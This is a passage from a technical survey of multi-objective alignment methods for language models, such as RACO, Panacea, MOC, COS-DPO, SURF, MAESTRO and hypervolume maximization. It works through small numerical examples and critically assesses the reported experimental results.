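*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) also uses no reward models. Its method, RACO, starts from loss weighting but changes the direction of each training step. Each objective i has its own DPO loss L_i, and the gradient g_i is the direction in parameter space that increases this loss fastest. Loss weighting moves the parameters in the direction opposite to the weighted average of the gradients, g₀ = w₁g₁ + ... + wₘgₘ. This can make one objective worse even when another direction would improve them all.

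Suppose a model has two parameters, the gradients are g₁ = (3, 0) and g₂ = (−1, 1), and the weights are equal. Then g₀ = (1, 0.5). For a small step, the changes per unit of step size are:

| Step against | Change in L₁ | Change in L₂ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weighted gradient (1, 0.5) | −3.0 | +0.5 |
| Corrected gradient (0.60, 0.90) | −1.8 | −0.3 |

The correction comes from conflict-averse gradient descent (CAGrad), a method developed for models that learn several tasks at once. Within a distance of c‖g₀‖ from g₀, where c is between 0 and 1, it looks for the direction that most helps whichever objective would otherwise gain least. The result is

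g₀ + c‖g₀‖ · u,

where u has length 1 and points along a mixture p₁g₁ + ... + pₘgₘ. In the example, c is 0.5 and the mixture consists entirely of g₂.

CAGrad can give a minor objective too much weight. In an example by Chen and colleagues with preference weights of 0.05 and 0.95, it gave the first objective 69% of the mixture, and the correction pointed partly against g₀ (the cosine of the angle between them was −0.46). RACO therefore caps each mixture coefficient p_i at the corresponding preference weight. In the example, this lowered the first coefficient to 0.05 and raised the cosine to 0.98.

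Chen and colleagues prove that RACO's parameters can only settle where the gradient of the weighted loss is zero. Training with plain loss weighting also seeks these points, so RACO changes the path training takes and perhaps which of these points a large network reaches. In their small example, RACO's weighted loss after one step was 0.39, compared with 0.42 for loss weighting. After 100 steps, loss weighting had practically reached the minimum of 0.20, and RACO was at 0.22. The proof assumes exact gradients over the whole dataset instead of the small-batch estimates used in practice, and it doesn't show that the resulting model is on the Pareto front.

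The first experiment used about 93,000 pairs of Reddit summaries, with quality and brevity as the objectives. In 60% of the pairs, the better summary was longer. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B at five weightings and compared RACO with loss weighting and AMoPO, an earlier method that doesn't use reward models. RACO had the best Pareto front on both models. With a weight of 0.8 on quality, it was the only method that also improved Llama's brevity score.

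That score is the average of σ( log π(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x) ) over 2,000 held-out pairs. When the objectives disagree about a pair, its quality and brevity scores add up to 1. Any rise in both averages must therefore come from pairs where the objectives don't conflict. RACO also did better on a second summarization test, which scored newly generated text for quality and faithfulness.

On BeaverTails, GPT-5.1 judged RACO's answers against those of the two baselines for four starting models, giving priority to harmlessness. With a helpfulness weight of 0.8, RACO won all eight comparisons, with win rates of 53% to 77%. At equal weights it won five of eight, and at a helpfulness weight of 0.2 its win rate was as low as 43%. Chen and colleagues attribute the weaker results to the judge's priorities, since RACO gave up a little harmlessness for much more helpfulness. But a developer who sets the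 helpfulness weight to 0.2 also gives priority to harmlessness.

The reported win rates are all multiples of 1/166, which suggests a test of only 83 or 166 prompts. At that size, results within about eight points of 50% could easily be due to chance, and these include the losses and several of the wins. Chen and colleagues also tuned c separately for different models, from 0.4 to 0.8, while loss weighting has no such setting. They did not test MODPO, so it remains unknown whether correcting the gradients works better than adding a margin.

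## Models that take the preference weights as input

MODPO needs a new training run for every weighting. A conditioned policy needs one run in total, because it receives the preference weights w along with the prompt and learns to change its answers when they change. Most of these methods repeat the same four steps:

1. Draw a prompt and a set of weights at random.
2. Show both to the model and let it write a response.
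3. Score the response on each objective and combine the scores using the weights.
4. Update the parameters to raise the combined score.

After training, the user sets the weights. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, give the standard objective as

average over w of [ w₁J₁(π_w) + ... + wₘJₘ(π_w) ],

where π_w is the model's behaviour when it receives w. In practice a KL penalty usually applies as well. If the model could adjust its behaviour at each weighting independently, this average would be highest when every π_w was the best policy for its own w. That is also the target of a separate multi-objective RLHF run, so in theory conditioning can match separate runs but not beat them.

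A real model uses nearly the same parameters at every weighting, so what it learns at one weighting can improve or worsen its answers at another. If training draws 11 weightings equally often, each gets an eleventh of the responses. The method therefore depends on training at the other weightings helping more than it harms.

### Where the weights enter

Rewards-in-Context, which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2024, replaces steps 3 and 4 with imitation. The developer scores existing responses, writes each response's scores into its prompt, and trains the model to reproduce the response. The model learns, for instance, what a response that scores 8 for helpfulness and 1 for harmlessness looks like. At inference, the system has to turn the user's weights into target scores. Lee and colleagues point out that this requires knowing the range of each reward beforehand.

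*Conditional Language Policy* (Wang, Kidambi and colleagues, 2024) mixes sets of parameters in proportions that depend on w. It mixes them during training, rather than only afterwards as rewarded soups do, so reinforcement learning improves the mixtures themselves.

MO-ODPO (Gupta and colleagues, 2025) puts the weights into the prompt as text and applies DPO to pairs of responses that the model generates during training. *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual form of such training. The model generates two responses to the same prompt and weights, each reward model's scores determine which one is preferred for its objective, and the loss is a weighted sum of the DPO losses for each objective.

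This applies the DPO loss weighting from the previous section to new responses. Each reward model is used only to choose the better response, so the loss ignores the size of the score gaps and treats a slightly less safe response the same as an extremely unsafe one.

*Panacea* (Zhong, Ma and colleagues, 2024) builds the preference weights into the network's parameters. *One Model for All* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes MOC, which writes them into the prompt. COS-DPO applies them to a learned prefix.

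| Method | How the weights enter | What training does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rewards-in-Context | Target scores in the prompt | Imitates responses with those scores |
| Conditional Language Policy | Proportions for mixing parameters | Raises a weighted reward |
| Panacea | Singular values in adapters | Raises a weighted sum of objectives |
| MO-ODPO | Text in the prompt | Applies DPO to newly written pairs |
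| MOC | Numbers in the prompt | Raises a weighted reward and penalizes missed targets |
| COS-DPO | Mask on a learned prefix | Lowers a weighted sum of DPO losses |

### How Panacea works

Panacea uses low-rank adapters. It writes the correction to each frozen parameter matrix W₀ as a sum of simple matrices, each the product of a column and a row, scaled by a number called a singular value:

W(w) = W₀ + (d₁u₁v₁ᵀ + ... + d₈u₈v₈ᵀ) + s · (w₁a₁b₁ᵀ + ... + wₘaₘbₘᵀ).

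The first bracket is the same for every user. The second has one term per objective, with the user's weights as its singular values. Training fits the columns, the rows, the eight values d and the scale s separately for each matrix. In a 7-billion-parameter model, an ordinary adapter with eight terms has nearly 20 million trainable parameters, so each additional objective adds about 2.5 million.

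Each training step draws w at random, inserts it into every adapted matrix, and computes each objective on a batch of data. It then combines the objectives using w and updates the parameters. The objectives can be RLHF rewards with a KL penalty, DPO losses or supervised losses. Zhong and colleagues draw the corners, where one objective has all the weight, more often than other weightings.

The learned values d typically lay between 0.00001 and 0.01, so unscaled preference weights could overwhelm them. Fixed values of the scale s between 0.00001 and 1 all produced clearly worse fronts than values learned for each matrix.

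Since the preference weights sum to one, the formula has a simple consequence:

W(0.7, 0.3) = 0.7 · W(1, 0) + 0.3 · W(0, 1).

For any preference weights, a trained Panacea model's parameters are therefore a weighted average of its parameters at the single-objective extremes. Unlike rewarded soups, which trains only the single-objective models, Panacea also trains the mixtures.

The two-parameter example from the section on soups shows how much taking the weights as input can help. If training draws the weight w on the first reward uniformly between 0 and 1, the best parameters that change linearly with w are x = 3 − 2w and y = −1.18 + 1.45w.

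| Method | Total at equal weights | r₁ when only r₁ counts | r₂ when only r₂ counts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Soup of two specialists | −3.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixture trained at all weights | −2.65 | −0.53 | −0.13 |
| Separate optimum for each weighting | −2.60 | 0 | 0 |

Training the mixture recovers almost all of the performance that the soup loses at equal weights, but performance gets worse at the extremes, where one objective has all the weight. Sampling the extremes more often during training would shift the balance back towards them.

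### What Panacea's guarantee assumes

Zhong and colleagues prove that Panacea recovers the entire Pareto front, for almost every weighting w, under two assumptions. The first is that the model can reach the maximum combined objective at every w. The second is that, at any fixed w, the model can produce any probability distribution over responses, given the right parameters.

The proof starts from the convexity result that weighted sums reach the whole front because policies can be random mixtures. If training has maximized the average over all weightings w, the model can't be suboptimal for any sizeable share of them, since improving it there would raise the average.

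The proof sets the objective value of a mixture of two policies equal to the weighted average of their separate values. This isn't exact when the objective includes a KL penalty, but the repair is small. The mixture's KL divergence is never more than the same weighted average of the two policies' divergences, so its objective value is at least the average used in the proof, which is enough for Geoffrion's theorem.

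The first assumption is harder to accept. Zhong and colleagues call both easy to satisfy, but the first requires one set of parameters to be optimal at every weighting. The two-parameter example violates this because the best parameters follow a curve, and Panacea can only follow a straight line. Large networks can produce the same behaviour in many ways, which makes the restriction milder, but nobody has shown that it disappears.

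A separate problem is that the optimal policy for a weighted sum can change abruptly when the weights change slightly. Without a KL penalty, a policy that takes the weights as input and chooses between A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1) can be optimal at every weighting. The user would still get only two points on the Pareto front, plus an arbitrary one at equal weights.

A KL penalty smooths the jump, but Panacea's reinforcement learning runs used a weak one, with β = 0.02. With that penalty, the probability of A in this example rises from 10% to 90% as the weight goes from 0.478 to 0.522. A user who moved the weight in steps of 0.1 would see three behaviours. Real rewards have different scales, so the width of the jump will differ.

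### Panacea's results from 2024

Zhong and colleagues ran their main tests on BeaverTails, using 7-billion-parameter Llama models they had first trained to follow instructions. In another test, they used supervised learning to train Llama-3-8B to be humorous, philosophical or helpful. The table lists hypervolumes, which are comparable only within the same row.

| Objectives and training | Rewarded soups | Panacea |
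| --- | --- | --- |
| Helpful, harmless; Llama-1, reinforcement learning | 517 | 915 |
| Helpful, harmless; Llama-1, DPO | 0.319 | 0.322 |
| Helpful, harmless; Llama-2, reinforcement learning | 519 | 840 |
| Helpful, harmless; Llama-2, DPO | 0.318 | 0.337 |
| Also concise; Llama-2, reinforcement learning | 13,519 | 17,097 |
| Also concise; Llama-2, DPO | 0.171 | 0.177 |
| Three chat styles; Llama-3, supervised | 0.29 | 0.50 |

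Panacea's lead was large with reinforcement learning and slight with DPO. Its lead widened as the number of chat styles increased to four and then five. A later section covers a test with ten styles.

The way Zhong and colleagues built the soups may explain part of the gap. They averaged the columns, singular values and rows of the specialists' adapters separately, then multiplied the averages. With two specialists and equal weights, this scales each specialist's own correction by 1/8 instead of 1/2. The remaining terms combine one specialist's columns with the other's rows or singular values. Multiplying out each specialist's correction before averaging would have avoided both problems.

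Panacea also beat 11 separately trained models on Llama-1. Zhong and colleagues suggest that learning about one objective helped with the other. This is possible, but the result also means the separate runs did not reach their own optima. Most of the experiments used a single random seed.

In the conversations, a user asks how a car can be stolen. The model refused when harmlessness had all the weight. At a harmlessness weight of 0.75, it already mentioned hacking and GPS spoofing. With all the weight on helpfulness, it listed several methods and added advice on prevention. The same control that gives a chemist franker answers can therefore also stop the model from refusing a request like this one, and Zhong and colleagues advise developers to restrict who can use the most helpful settings.

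### MOC: weights that are also targets

MOC (multi-objective control), by He and colleagues, adds a marker for each reward to the prompt, followed by that reward's weight. The model trains on 11 preset weightings, from (0, 1) to (1, 0) in steps of 0.1. Each prompt in a batch gets one weighting drawn from this set, and the model's response is scored on every objective. PPO then updates the model using a separate estimate of expected reward for each objective.

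The weights have a second job in MOC, as the target that the model's average scores should approach. Training maximizes

c · (w₁J₁ + ... + wₘJₘ) − (1 − c) · max(0, MSE − φ),

where MSE is the mean squared difference between the average normalized scores and w, and φ is a tolerance, set to 0.1. He and colleagues started from a stricter problem, in which staying within the tolerance was a hard requirement at every weighting. In the relaxed version, missing the target only incurs a penalty.

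A small fishing game shows why a target can help. An agent has 200 steps, and in each it either fishes or gathers wood, succeeding half the time. It collects about 100 items however it divides its time, so the Pareto front is a straight line from 100 fish to 100 pieces of wood. With unequal weights, a weighted sum is highest at one end of that line, and in most cases agents trained on weighted sums collected mainly one item. A single MOC agent produced mixtures close to the requested proportions.

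MOC chooses c using a method that Désidéri published in 2009. Let g be the direction in parameter space that raises the weighted reward fastest, and h the direction that reduces the penalty fastest. The method picks the c between 0 and 1 that makes c·g + (1 − c)·h as short as possible. If g = (2, 0) and h = (−1, 1), then c = 0.4 and the combined direction is (0.2, 0.6). A small step in that direction improves both terms at the same rate, 0.4 per unit of step size. When the shortest combination has length zero, no small step improves both terms to first order.

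Computing these directions for a large model requires a separate backward pass for each objective. MOC avoids this by choosing c from the advantages of the responses alone, which keeps the compute close to that of ordinary RLHF. He and colleagues justify the shortcut as minimizing an upper bound, but they don't prove that the resulting step still improves both terms. Their proof also drops a division by the old model's probability for the response, which can only make the expression smaller, so the result isn't an upper bound as stated. The missing factor doesn't change which c is best, at least for a single response.

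The targets themselves are odd. MOC normalizes each score as

(score − running mean) / (2 × standard deviation) + 1.

A target of 1 therefore corresponds to an average score, 0.5 to one standard deviation below average, and 0 to two below. Suppose the weights are 0.7 and 0.3 and a model scores exactly average on both objectives, so its normalized scores are (1, 1). The mean squared difference between scores and weights is 0.29, well above the tolerance. With c = 0.5, the published gradient formula multiplies the first objective's update by 0.35 − 0.15 = 0.2 and the second's by 0.15 − 0.35 = −0.2. Training then lowers the second score, although the user gave that objective a positive weight. This makes the model's behaviours more distinct and the model easier to steer, but a user who cares somewhat about humour could get less of it without having asked for that.

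He et al. tested MOC with Llama-2-7B on Anthropic's assistant data. They measured control with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when the trade-offs follow the order of the weights exactly and −1 when the order is reversed.

| Method | Hypervolume: humour and helpfulness | Hypervolume: harmlessness and helpfulness | Kendall's tau on the two pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MOC | 14.18 | 10.22 | 1.00, 1.00 |
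| Rewards-in-Context | 6.69 | 9.26 | 0.78, 0.91 |
| Multi-objective RLHF | 6.77 | 9.05 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Rewarded soups | 6.10 | 8.91 | 1.00, 0.96 |

MOC had by far the largest hypervolume on the first pair and led by about 10% on the second. Multi-objective RLHF was at a disadvantage on hypervolume because it had five models, while MOC had 11 settings. The two methods tied on ordering. MOC also beat MODPO by 10.22 to 3.75, but that comparison included only one MODPO model, trained at equal weights.

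MOC's steering became less reliable when harmlessness, helpfulness and humour were combined. Its Kendall's tau fell to 0.83 for harmlessness, 0.51 for helpfulness and 0.65 for humour. Rewards-in-Context scored 0.23, 0.34 and 0.43 on the same objectives, and its hypervolume was 27.6, compared with 50.3 for MOC.

These newer results suggest that the 2024 methods have been surpassed, but the rankings vary between experiments. Rewards-in-Context did slightly better than soups in the MOC tests. In the Bone Soup experiments, it did far worse than soups on assistant tasks and far better on summaries. Lee and colleagues report that MAESTRO, covered in the next section, beats other single-model methods, though the new method's developers again ran the comparison.

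### Adjusting the KL penalty after training

*COS-DPO* (Ren, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) uses an ordinary preference dataset to train a model conditioned on the weights. The method, first called HyperDPO, draws new weights at each step and trains on the weighted sum of the objectives' DPO losses. In a language model, the weights are turned into a mask on a prefix, a few learned vectors placed before the prompt. One motivation was product search at Amazon, where the importance of each objective varies between product categories and retraining for every change is slow.

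COS-DPO also lets the user change the strength of the KL penalty after training. The DPO loss depends on the policy only through β · log(π/π₀), so a model with twice the β and half the log-ratio has exactly the same loss. The best model at strength cβ is therefore

log π_new = (1 − 1/c) log π₀ + (1/c) log π_w + constant.

In the earlier example with A and B, suppose the starting odds are even, β = 0.1 and the weight on helpfulness is 0.6. The trained model produces A 88% of the time. With c = 2, the formula halves the log-odds, which lowers this to 73%, the same as retraining at β = 0.2. With c = 1/2, it rises to 98%.

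For text, the formula is exact for whole responses but approximate when applied token by token, as in multi-objective decoding. The method also requires running the starting model alongside the trained one. Ren and colleagues claim it covers the whole Pareto front only if the network has enough capacity and the front is smooth and convex.

### Testing whether the weights steer

A steerable model's scores should change in the right order as the weights change, cover a useful range, and leave no large gaps. No common measure checks all three properties. As an example, four invented models are tested at helpfulness weights of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Each harmlessness score is 10 minus the helpfulness score, and hypervolume uses (0, 0) as its reference point.

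| Model | Helpfulness scores | Kendall's tau | Largest step | Hypervolume |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steady | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 1 | 2 | 41 |
| Ignores the weights | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | undefined | 0 | 25 |
| Two behaviours | 1, 1.1, 1.2, 8.9, 9 | 1 | 7.7 | 19.3 |
| Scrambled | 5, 1, 9, 3, 7 | 0.2 | 8 | 41 |

The two-behaviour model gets a perfect score on Kendall's tau. The steady and scrambled models have the same hypervolume, and the model that ignores the weights has a higher hypervolume than the two-behaviour model.

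Zhong and colleagues report two measures of how evenly points are spaced along the front. Both are based on the distances between points, and lower values count as better, so even a model that ignored the weights would score a perfect zero on both. This helps explain why soups beat Panacea on both measures in the Llama-2 reinforcement learning test on helpfulness and harmlessness, despite covering a much smaller hypervolume.

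A model that ignores the weights may lose very little reward during training. In the example with A and B at β = 0.1, such a model can do no better than a coin flip, which scores 0.5. If training draws weights evenly from 0 to 1, the best conditioned policy averages 0.69 after the KL penalty. If every draw lies between 0.4 and 0.6, it averages only 0.515, so using the weights gains the model just 0.015. A similar problem has come up in practice. According to Lee and colleagues, Gupta and colleagues had to tune how MO-ODPO draws its weights for each task to keep it from collapsing onto a few behaviours.

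Xie and colleagues found that a trained MO-ODPO model's responses under different weightings had heavily overlapping scores. To reduce the overlap, they added a loss that takes a response written under one weighting and lowers its probability under another, drawn at random. This makes behaviours easier to tell apart, but it can penalize good answers. In the tax example from the first section, a list of lawful deductions might be the best response at every weighting, but the loss discourages the model from giving it at more than one. The loss also applies equally whether the two weightings are far apart or nearly identical. A strong KL penalty should produce some overlap anyway.

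Another test uses weightings that are rare or absent in training. He and colleagues tried four groups of new weightings for each of two pairs of objectives. MOC ordered all of them correctly, while Rewards-in-Context made ordering errors in five of the eight groups. The test was easy, however, because every new weight was within 0.05 of one used to train MOC, and He and colleagues describe it as interpolation. Panacea has an advantage here by design, since a small change in w changes its parameters only slightly. A model that receives the weights as text has to learn that 0.49 and 0.50 mean nearly the same thing.

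### Reach, and the user's own weights

Most of these methods still aim for the best weighted sum at each w. The developer no longer has to choose one trade-off before training, but the methods don't extend the set of trade-offs that weighted sums can reach. The sudden jumps also remain, so a perfectly trained policy can look just like a model that has collapsed onto two behaviours.

MOC's target term is a partial exception, as the fishing game shows. Panacea can also use Chebyshev scalarization, which Zhong and colleagues tried with DPO on helpfulness and harmlessness. Chebyshev scalarization gave a slightly lower hypervolume than the weighted sum on both models (0.317 vs. 0.322 and 0.334 vs. 0.337).

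Users also have to know which weights to enter. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to find the right weights for a particular person, and suggest trying several, since switching takes almost no computation. This is practical with two objectives and one slider, but more objectives mean many more settings to try. The same weight, such as 0.7, can also have very different effects depending on the scales of the rewards.

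Existing preference labels don't readily show which weights to use. Zhong and colleagues show that if annotators judge responses by different weighted sums of the same rewards, RLHF on their pooled labels optimizes for the average of their weights. If half the labels come from people who give helpfulness a weight of 0.9 and half from people who give it 0.1, the model is trained toward a weight of 0.5, which neither group uses. A policy that takes the weights as input could serve both groups, but only if someone first worked out each group's weights.

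## Choosing which weightings to train on

An evenly spaced grid of weights rarely gives evenly spaced trade-offs. Das and Dennis reported this in the 1997 paper that also warned about dents in the front, and Lee and colleagues describe the resulting spread of Pareto points as very uneven. The problem arises even when weighted sums can reach every trade-off on the front.

The earlier example with responses A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1) shows how uneven the result can be. From an even start with β = 0.1, the best policy gives A with probability σ((2w − 1)/β), where w is the weight on helpfulness:

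| Weight w | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P(A) | 0.0003 | 0.018 | 0.5 | 0.982 | 0.9997 |

Five training runs produce only three noticeably different behaviours. Solving the formula for the weight gives

w = 1/2 + (β/2) · log( P(A) / (1 − P(A)) ),

so a model that gives A a quarter of the time needs w = 0.445, and one that gives it three quarters of the time needs w = 0.555. Real language models come with no such formula, so a developer has to find these weights by training.

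### Moving the weights until the gaps are equal

Jiang, Huang and Chen (2026), in *SURF*, treat the weight as a dial that moves a model along the front at a varying speed. For a single prompt with a KL penalty, they derive this speed exactly. In the example it is nearly 600 times as high at w = 0.5 as at w = 0.1. For other problems, their algorithm estimates it from trained models:

1. Start with evenly spaced weights from 0 to 1.
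2. Train one model per weight for a short time, continuing from that model's previous parameters.
3. Measure the distance between the scores of neighbouring models, and add up the distances from one end of the front to the other. This shows what fraction of the front's length lies before each weight.
4. Draw a smooth curve through these fractions and average it with the previous estimate, which dampens noise.
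5. Choose the weights at which the curve reaches equally spaced fractions, and return to step 2.

Suppose the developer applies this to A and B with five weights, trains every model to its optimum, uses straight lines for the curve and skips the averaging. The second weight, which should end up at 0.445, then moves as follows:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Second weight | 0.250 | 0.373 | 0.426 | 0.441 | 0.444 |
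| P(A) | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.25 |

Jiang and colleagues prove that the procedure converges for weighted sums of two objectives if the scores change smoothly with the weight and never stop changing. Each round multiplies the error by at most 1 − α/4, where α is the newest estimate's share of the average (at most 0.5). The error stops shrinking at a level proportional to 1/N², where N is the number of gaps between models.

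This guarantee is weak for realistic runs. With α = 0.3, seven rounds are guaranteed only to cut the reducible error to 58% of its initial value. The theorem also requires a large N when the speed varies a lot. In the A and B example, the highest speed is about 3,900 times the lowest, so N would have to exceed some constant times 3,900^1.5 (about 240,000). The procedure did well with five models, so the theorem is far too pessimistic about the method.

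For the language-model test, Jiang and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to summarize Reddit posts, with one reward for quality and one for faithfulness. After a shared warm start, the even grid and SURF each used six models, with 12 epochs per model. SURF started from the grid's models after epoch 5, then adjusted the four middle weights over seven rounds.

| Measure | Rewarded soups | Even grid | SURF |
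| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hypervolume | 0.75 | 3.76 | 4.03 |
| Standard deviation of the gaps, divided by their mean | 1.69 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Largest gap divided by smallest | 161 | 5.9 | 2.9 |

SURF's spacing is clearly more even by the second measure. The gain in hypervolume is smaller than one standard deviation, and the last measure is very noisy, with a standard deviation of 5.4 for SURF. These standard deviations come from ten batches of 64 prompts, so they don't show how much the results would change with a second training run.

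The two rewards also conflict only mildly. Lee and colleagues found that the same two reward models agreed on which of two responses was better 44% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness agreed 26% of the time. SURF's language-model test therefore provides little evidence about objectives that conflict strongly.

Even spacing is also of little use by itself. In Deep Sea Treasure, a simple game in which an agent trades treasure against travel time, soups had the most even spacing of the five methods compared, but their scores fell short of the front. SURF's hypervolume was a quarter larger than the soups' and twice that of the even grid.

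The rewards' units also affect which points count as evenly spaced. If one reward varies ten times as much as the other, it mostly determines the distances between points. With three objectives, the front becomes a surface, which has no single length to divide into equal parts. Jiang and colleagues leave that case to future work.

### Training on the weightings with the lowest scores

A conditioned policy needs only one training run, but the developer must still choose how often to sample each weighting during that run. A common choice is the Dirichlet distribution, which has one positive parameter per objective. If all the parameters are 1, every weighting is equally likely. Setting them all to the same value above 1 favours balanced weightings, while a shared value below 1 favours extreme ones.

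Lee and colleagues tried values of 0.5, 1 and 5 on Anthropic's assistant data. The value 5 gave the best front of the three for harmlessness and helpfulness, but the worst for humour and helpfulness. Their method, MAESTRO, therefore changes the parameters α during training. It sets the policy, with network parameters θ, against an adversary that chooses α:

max over θ, min over α of: average over w ~ Dir(α) of [ w₁J₁(π_w) + ... + wₘJₘ(π_w) ].

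The argument for this objective is that the average score can be high even when the policy does badly at a small group of weightings. Suppose a change to the policy raises the weighted score by 1 at 90% of weightings and lowers it by 1 at the rest. The average rises by 0.8, so ordinary training accepts the change. An adversary can respond by drawing the other 10% more often.

Each iteration of MAESTRO has five steps:

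1. Draw eight prompts, each with a weighting from the current distribution, and let the policy respond.
2. Turn each reward score into a soft rank between 0 and 1, the average of σ(lead) over the other seven responses. This puts the objectives on a common scale. Then combine the ranks, using the weights, into one number R per response.
3. For each objective i, compute gᵢ, the average of (R − mean R) × (log wᵢ − its expected value under the current distribution).
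4. Multiply αᵢ by exp(−ηgᵢ), keeping it between 0.001 and 100. The step size η is 0.1 with two objectives and 0.3 with three.
5. Draw 64 prompts with weightings from the new distribution, and update the policy with PPO on the ordinary weighted reward.

If responses generated with a low weight on objective i perform poorly, gᵢ tends to be positive and αᵢ falls, so training draws low weights on that objective more often.

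The weakness of this scheme is that even the best policy can score low at some weightings. With A and B, every policy scores exactly 0.5 at equal weights, while the best policy scores 0.9 at w = 0.9 (leaving aside the KL penalty). Against the best policy, an adversary moves towards equal weights, where the policy has nothing left to learn. A policy that ignores the weights and always flips a coin scores 0.5 everywhere, so its worst case is as good as the best policy's.

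An adversary that selected the weighting with the largest shortfall from the best attainable score would avoid this. But calculating the shortfall requires the best score at each weighting, which takes the separate training runs that MAESTRO avoids. Lee and colleagues report that their adversary did concentrate on the middle of the range, which they consider desirable because the objectives conflict there. They acknowledge that a policy can be optimal for the minimax objective without being Pareto optimal at every weighting, and they call the adversary's update a heuristic.

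The case for MAESTRO therefore depends on its results. The main tests used Llama-2-7B with Anthropic's assistant data, BeaverTails and Reddit summaries. The table shows BeaverTails results averaged over five seeds. Its last two columns are for harmlessness and helpfulness, and "lowest score" is each method's weighted score at the weighting where it does worst.

| Method | Hypervolume: harmless, helpful | Hypervolume: humorous, helpful | Lowest score | GPU hours |
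| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rewarded soups | 8.79 | 5.54 | 0.29 | 18.5 |
| Bone Soup | 9.48 | 6.98 | 0.41 | at least 18.8 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 6.60 | 4.55 | 0.02 | 20.1 |
| Panacea | 7.72 | 4.46 | 0.32 | 20.4 |
| MAESTRO | 10.59 | 8.87 | 0.76 | 8.95 |

Eleven separate runs of multi-objective RLHF took 101.94 GPU hours, or 9.27 each, and MAESTRO took about as many GPU hours as one of those runs. It used less compute than the eleven runs because it trains a single conditioned policy for one epoch. Training the same policy with a fixed distribution of weights should take about as many GPU hours as MAESTRO.

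The adversary's contribution is less clear. It did much better than the three fixed distributions when the objectives were humour and helpfulness, but only modestly better when they were harmlessness and helpfulness, so most of the lead over Panacea on the second pair probably has other causes. Lee and colleagues had to write their own version of Panacea, and they left out Bone Soup's final extrapolation step because the released code tunes it on data that overlap with the training set. On Reddit summaries, MAESTRO and Bone Soup nearly tied on hypervolume (1.48 and 1.47), and Bone Soup had the better lowest score.

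None of the tests had more than three objectives. A Dirichlet distribution can also target hard weightings only coarsely. With two objectives it can favour one region or both extremes, but it can't favour weights near 0.25 and 0.75 at the same time.

### Covering the front without stating weights

Hypervolume maximization (HaM), which Mukherjee and colleagues proposed in 2024, needs no weights. It trains several policies together so that they cover as much of the score space as possible, and the user picks one afterwards. The policies share one transformer and differ only in their output layers, so five of them use little more memory than one.

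For two policies with scores (a₁, b₁) and (a₂, b₂), HaM maximizes

a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ − min(a₁, a₂) · min(b₁, b₂),

which is their hypervolume measured from (0, 0). A second policy identical to the first would add nothing, so the objective rewards policies for being different. Where the front bulges outward, this amounts to choosing the weights automatically. On a front shaped like a quarter circle, for example, two policies cover the most area at (0.85, 0.53) and (0.53, 0.85). The same two points maximize weighted sums with weights of 0.62 and 0.38, one way round or the other.

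The general formula has a term for every nonempty subset of policies, so it has 31 terms for five policies and over a million for twenty. Mukherjee and colleagues describe a random approximation that requires less computation, but they didn't need it for their experiments.

HaM, however, learns from existing responses, and the scores a and b are averages of rᵢ(x, y) · log π(y|x) for each objective i, rather than average rewards. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the scores are rescaled to the same range. A policy that maximizes one of these scores imitates each response in proportion to its reward. If two equally common responses have rewards of 1 and 0.5, even a policy that maximizes only that objective's score gives the worse response a third of the time.

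Mukherjee and colleagues compared five HaM policies with Rewards-in-Context and with five models trained on weighted sums of these scores. They used three setups, one with a 6.7-billion-parameter OPT model and two with a 350-million-parameter OPT model trained in different ways. On harmlessness and humour, HaM's front dominated those of both other methods in all three setups. On harmlessness and helpfulness, it dominated both in one setup, only the weighted sums in another, and neither in the third.

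These fronts are hard to interpret because each point is one policy's score on one cluster of prompts, out of 200 prompts in total. A point can reach the front because its prompts are easy. Mukherjee and colleagues also left out soups and multi-objective RLHF on the grounds that Rewards-in-Context had already beaten both, but in the MAESTRO tests, Rewards-in-Context did much worse than soups on both assistant pairs.

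Lu, Wang and colleagues have since used hypervolume as a training signal in their 2025 dynamic reward weighting method, whereas SURF and MAESTRO use it only to measure results.

### Gaps that new weights can fill, and gaps they can't

If a plot shows several models near each end of the front and none in between, the developer may have chosen poorly spaced weightings, or it may be that no weighting produces a model in the middle.

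Jiang and colleagues illustrate the second case with two mathematical test problems whose fronts curve inward. With a weighted sum, 16 evenly spaced weights reached only the two ends of each front, and no other choice of weights would have added a third point. Chebyshev scalarization gave 16 distinct points, but their spacing was slightly uneven. The largest gap was 1.66 times the smallest on one front and 1.86 times on the other. SURF reduced both ratios to 1.00.

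With a language model, nobody knows the shape of the front in advance. The simplest way to check whether a gap can be filled is to train a new model at a weight between those of the two models on either side, and to repeat this if the new model matches one of them. In the A and B example at β = 0.1, a model trained at 0.445 falls between those trained at 0.3 and 0.5. Without a KL penalty, no new weight would help, because the best policy switches abruptly from B to A at 0.5. But a few failed attempts don't prove that a gap can't be filled, because a very weak penalty is easy to mistake for none. At β = 0.01, for example, P(A) rises from 10% to 90% between weights of 0.489 and 0.511.

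SURF can waste training on a gap of the second kind. It measures a long distance between two neighbouring weights and moves more weights between them, but each new model lands at one end of the gap or the other. The convergence theorem's assumptions exclude this case.

A front can also be short because the objectives barely conflict. Lee and colleagues replaced their reward for summary quality with one that ranked summaries almost independently of faithfulness. MAESTRO then gave nearly the same response at every weighting. Separate RLHF runs spread out only slightly, which suggests there was little trade-off between the objectives.

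When no weighting produces a model in the gap between two models' scores, switching randomly between those two models still gives average scores inside the gap. Training a single model to reach a chosen point in the gap calls for a different way of combining the scores, such as Chebyshev scalarization.

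## Chebyshev scalarization

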